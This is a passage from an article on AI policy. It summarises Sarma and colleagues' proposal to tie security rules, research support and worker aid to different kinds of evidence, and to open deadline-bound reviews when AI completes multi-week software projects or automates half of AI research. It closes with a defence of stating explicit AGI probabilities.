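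They also recommend basing each policy on the kind of evidence that suits it. Security rules should depend on what a model can do before its release, because a dangerous ability matters as soon as it exists. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for workers can wait for signs that AI is displacing them, but governments have to start earlier on the necessary laws and funding, which take years to arrange.

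Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for reassessing plans that assume a late AGI: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The first trigger needs a specified success rate. If the 50% horizon is now a working week and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach two weeks in early 2027. The 80% horizon would get there eight or nine months later, if success falls off with task length as it did for Mythos. Sarma and colleagues don't want either trigger to set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated many benchmarks without any single result changing policy much, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. Crossing either threshold should start a review with a deadline, and the reviewers should decide how to respond.

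The strongest objection to this calculation is that it makes guesses look more precise than they are. Nobody can tell a 40% chance of AGI from a 35% one, and reasonable choices of inputs gave answers from 8% to 80%. Anyone who quotes the 40% should also give the range and the main assumptions. But a decision implies a number even if the person making it refuses to choose one. An official who turns down the testing team, which costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 20, is acting as if the chance were below 5%, and others can't question that figure until she states it.
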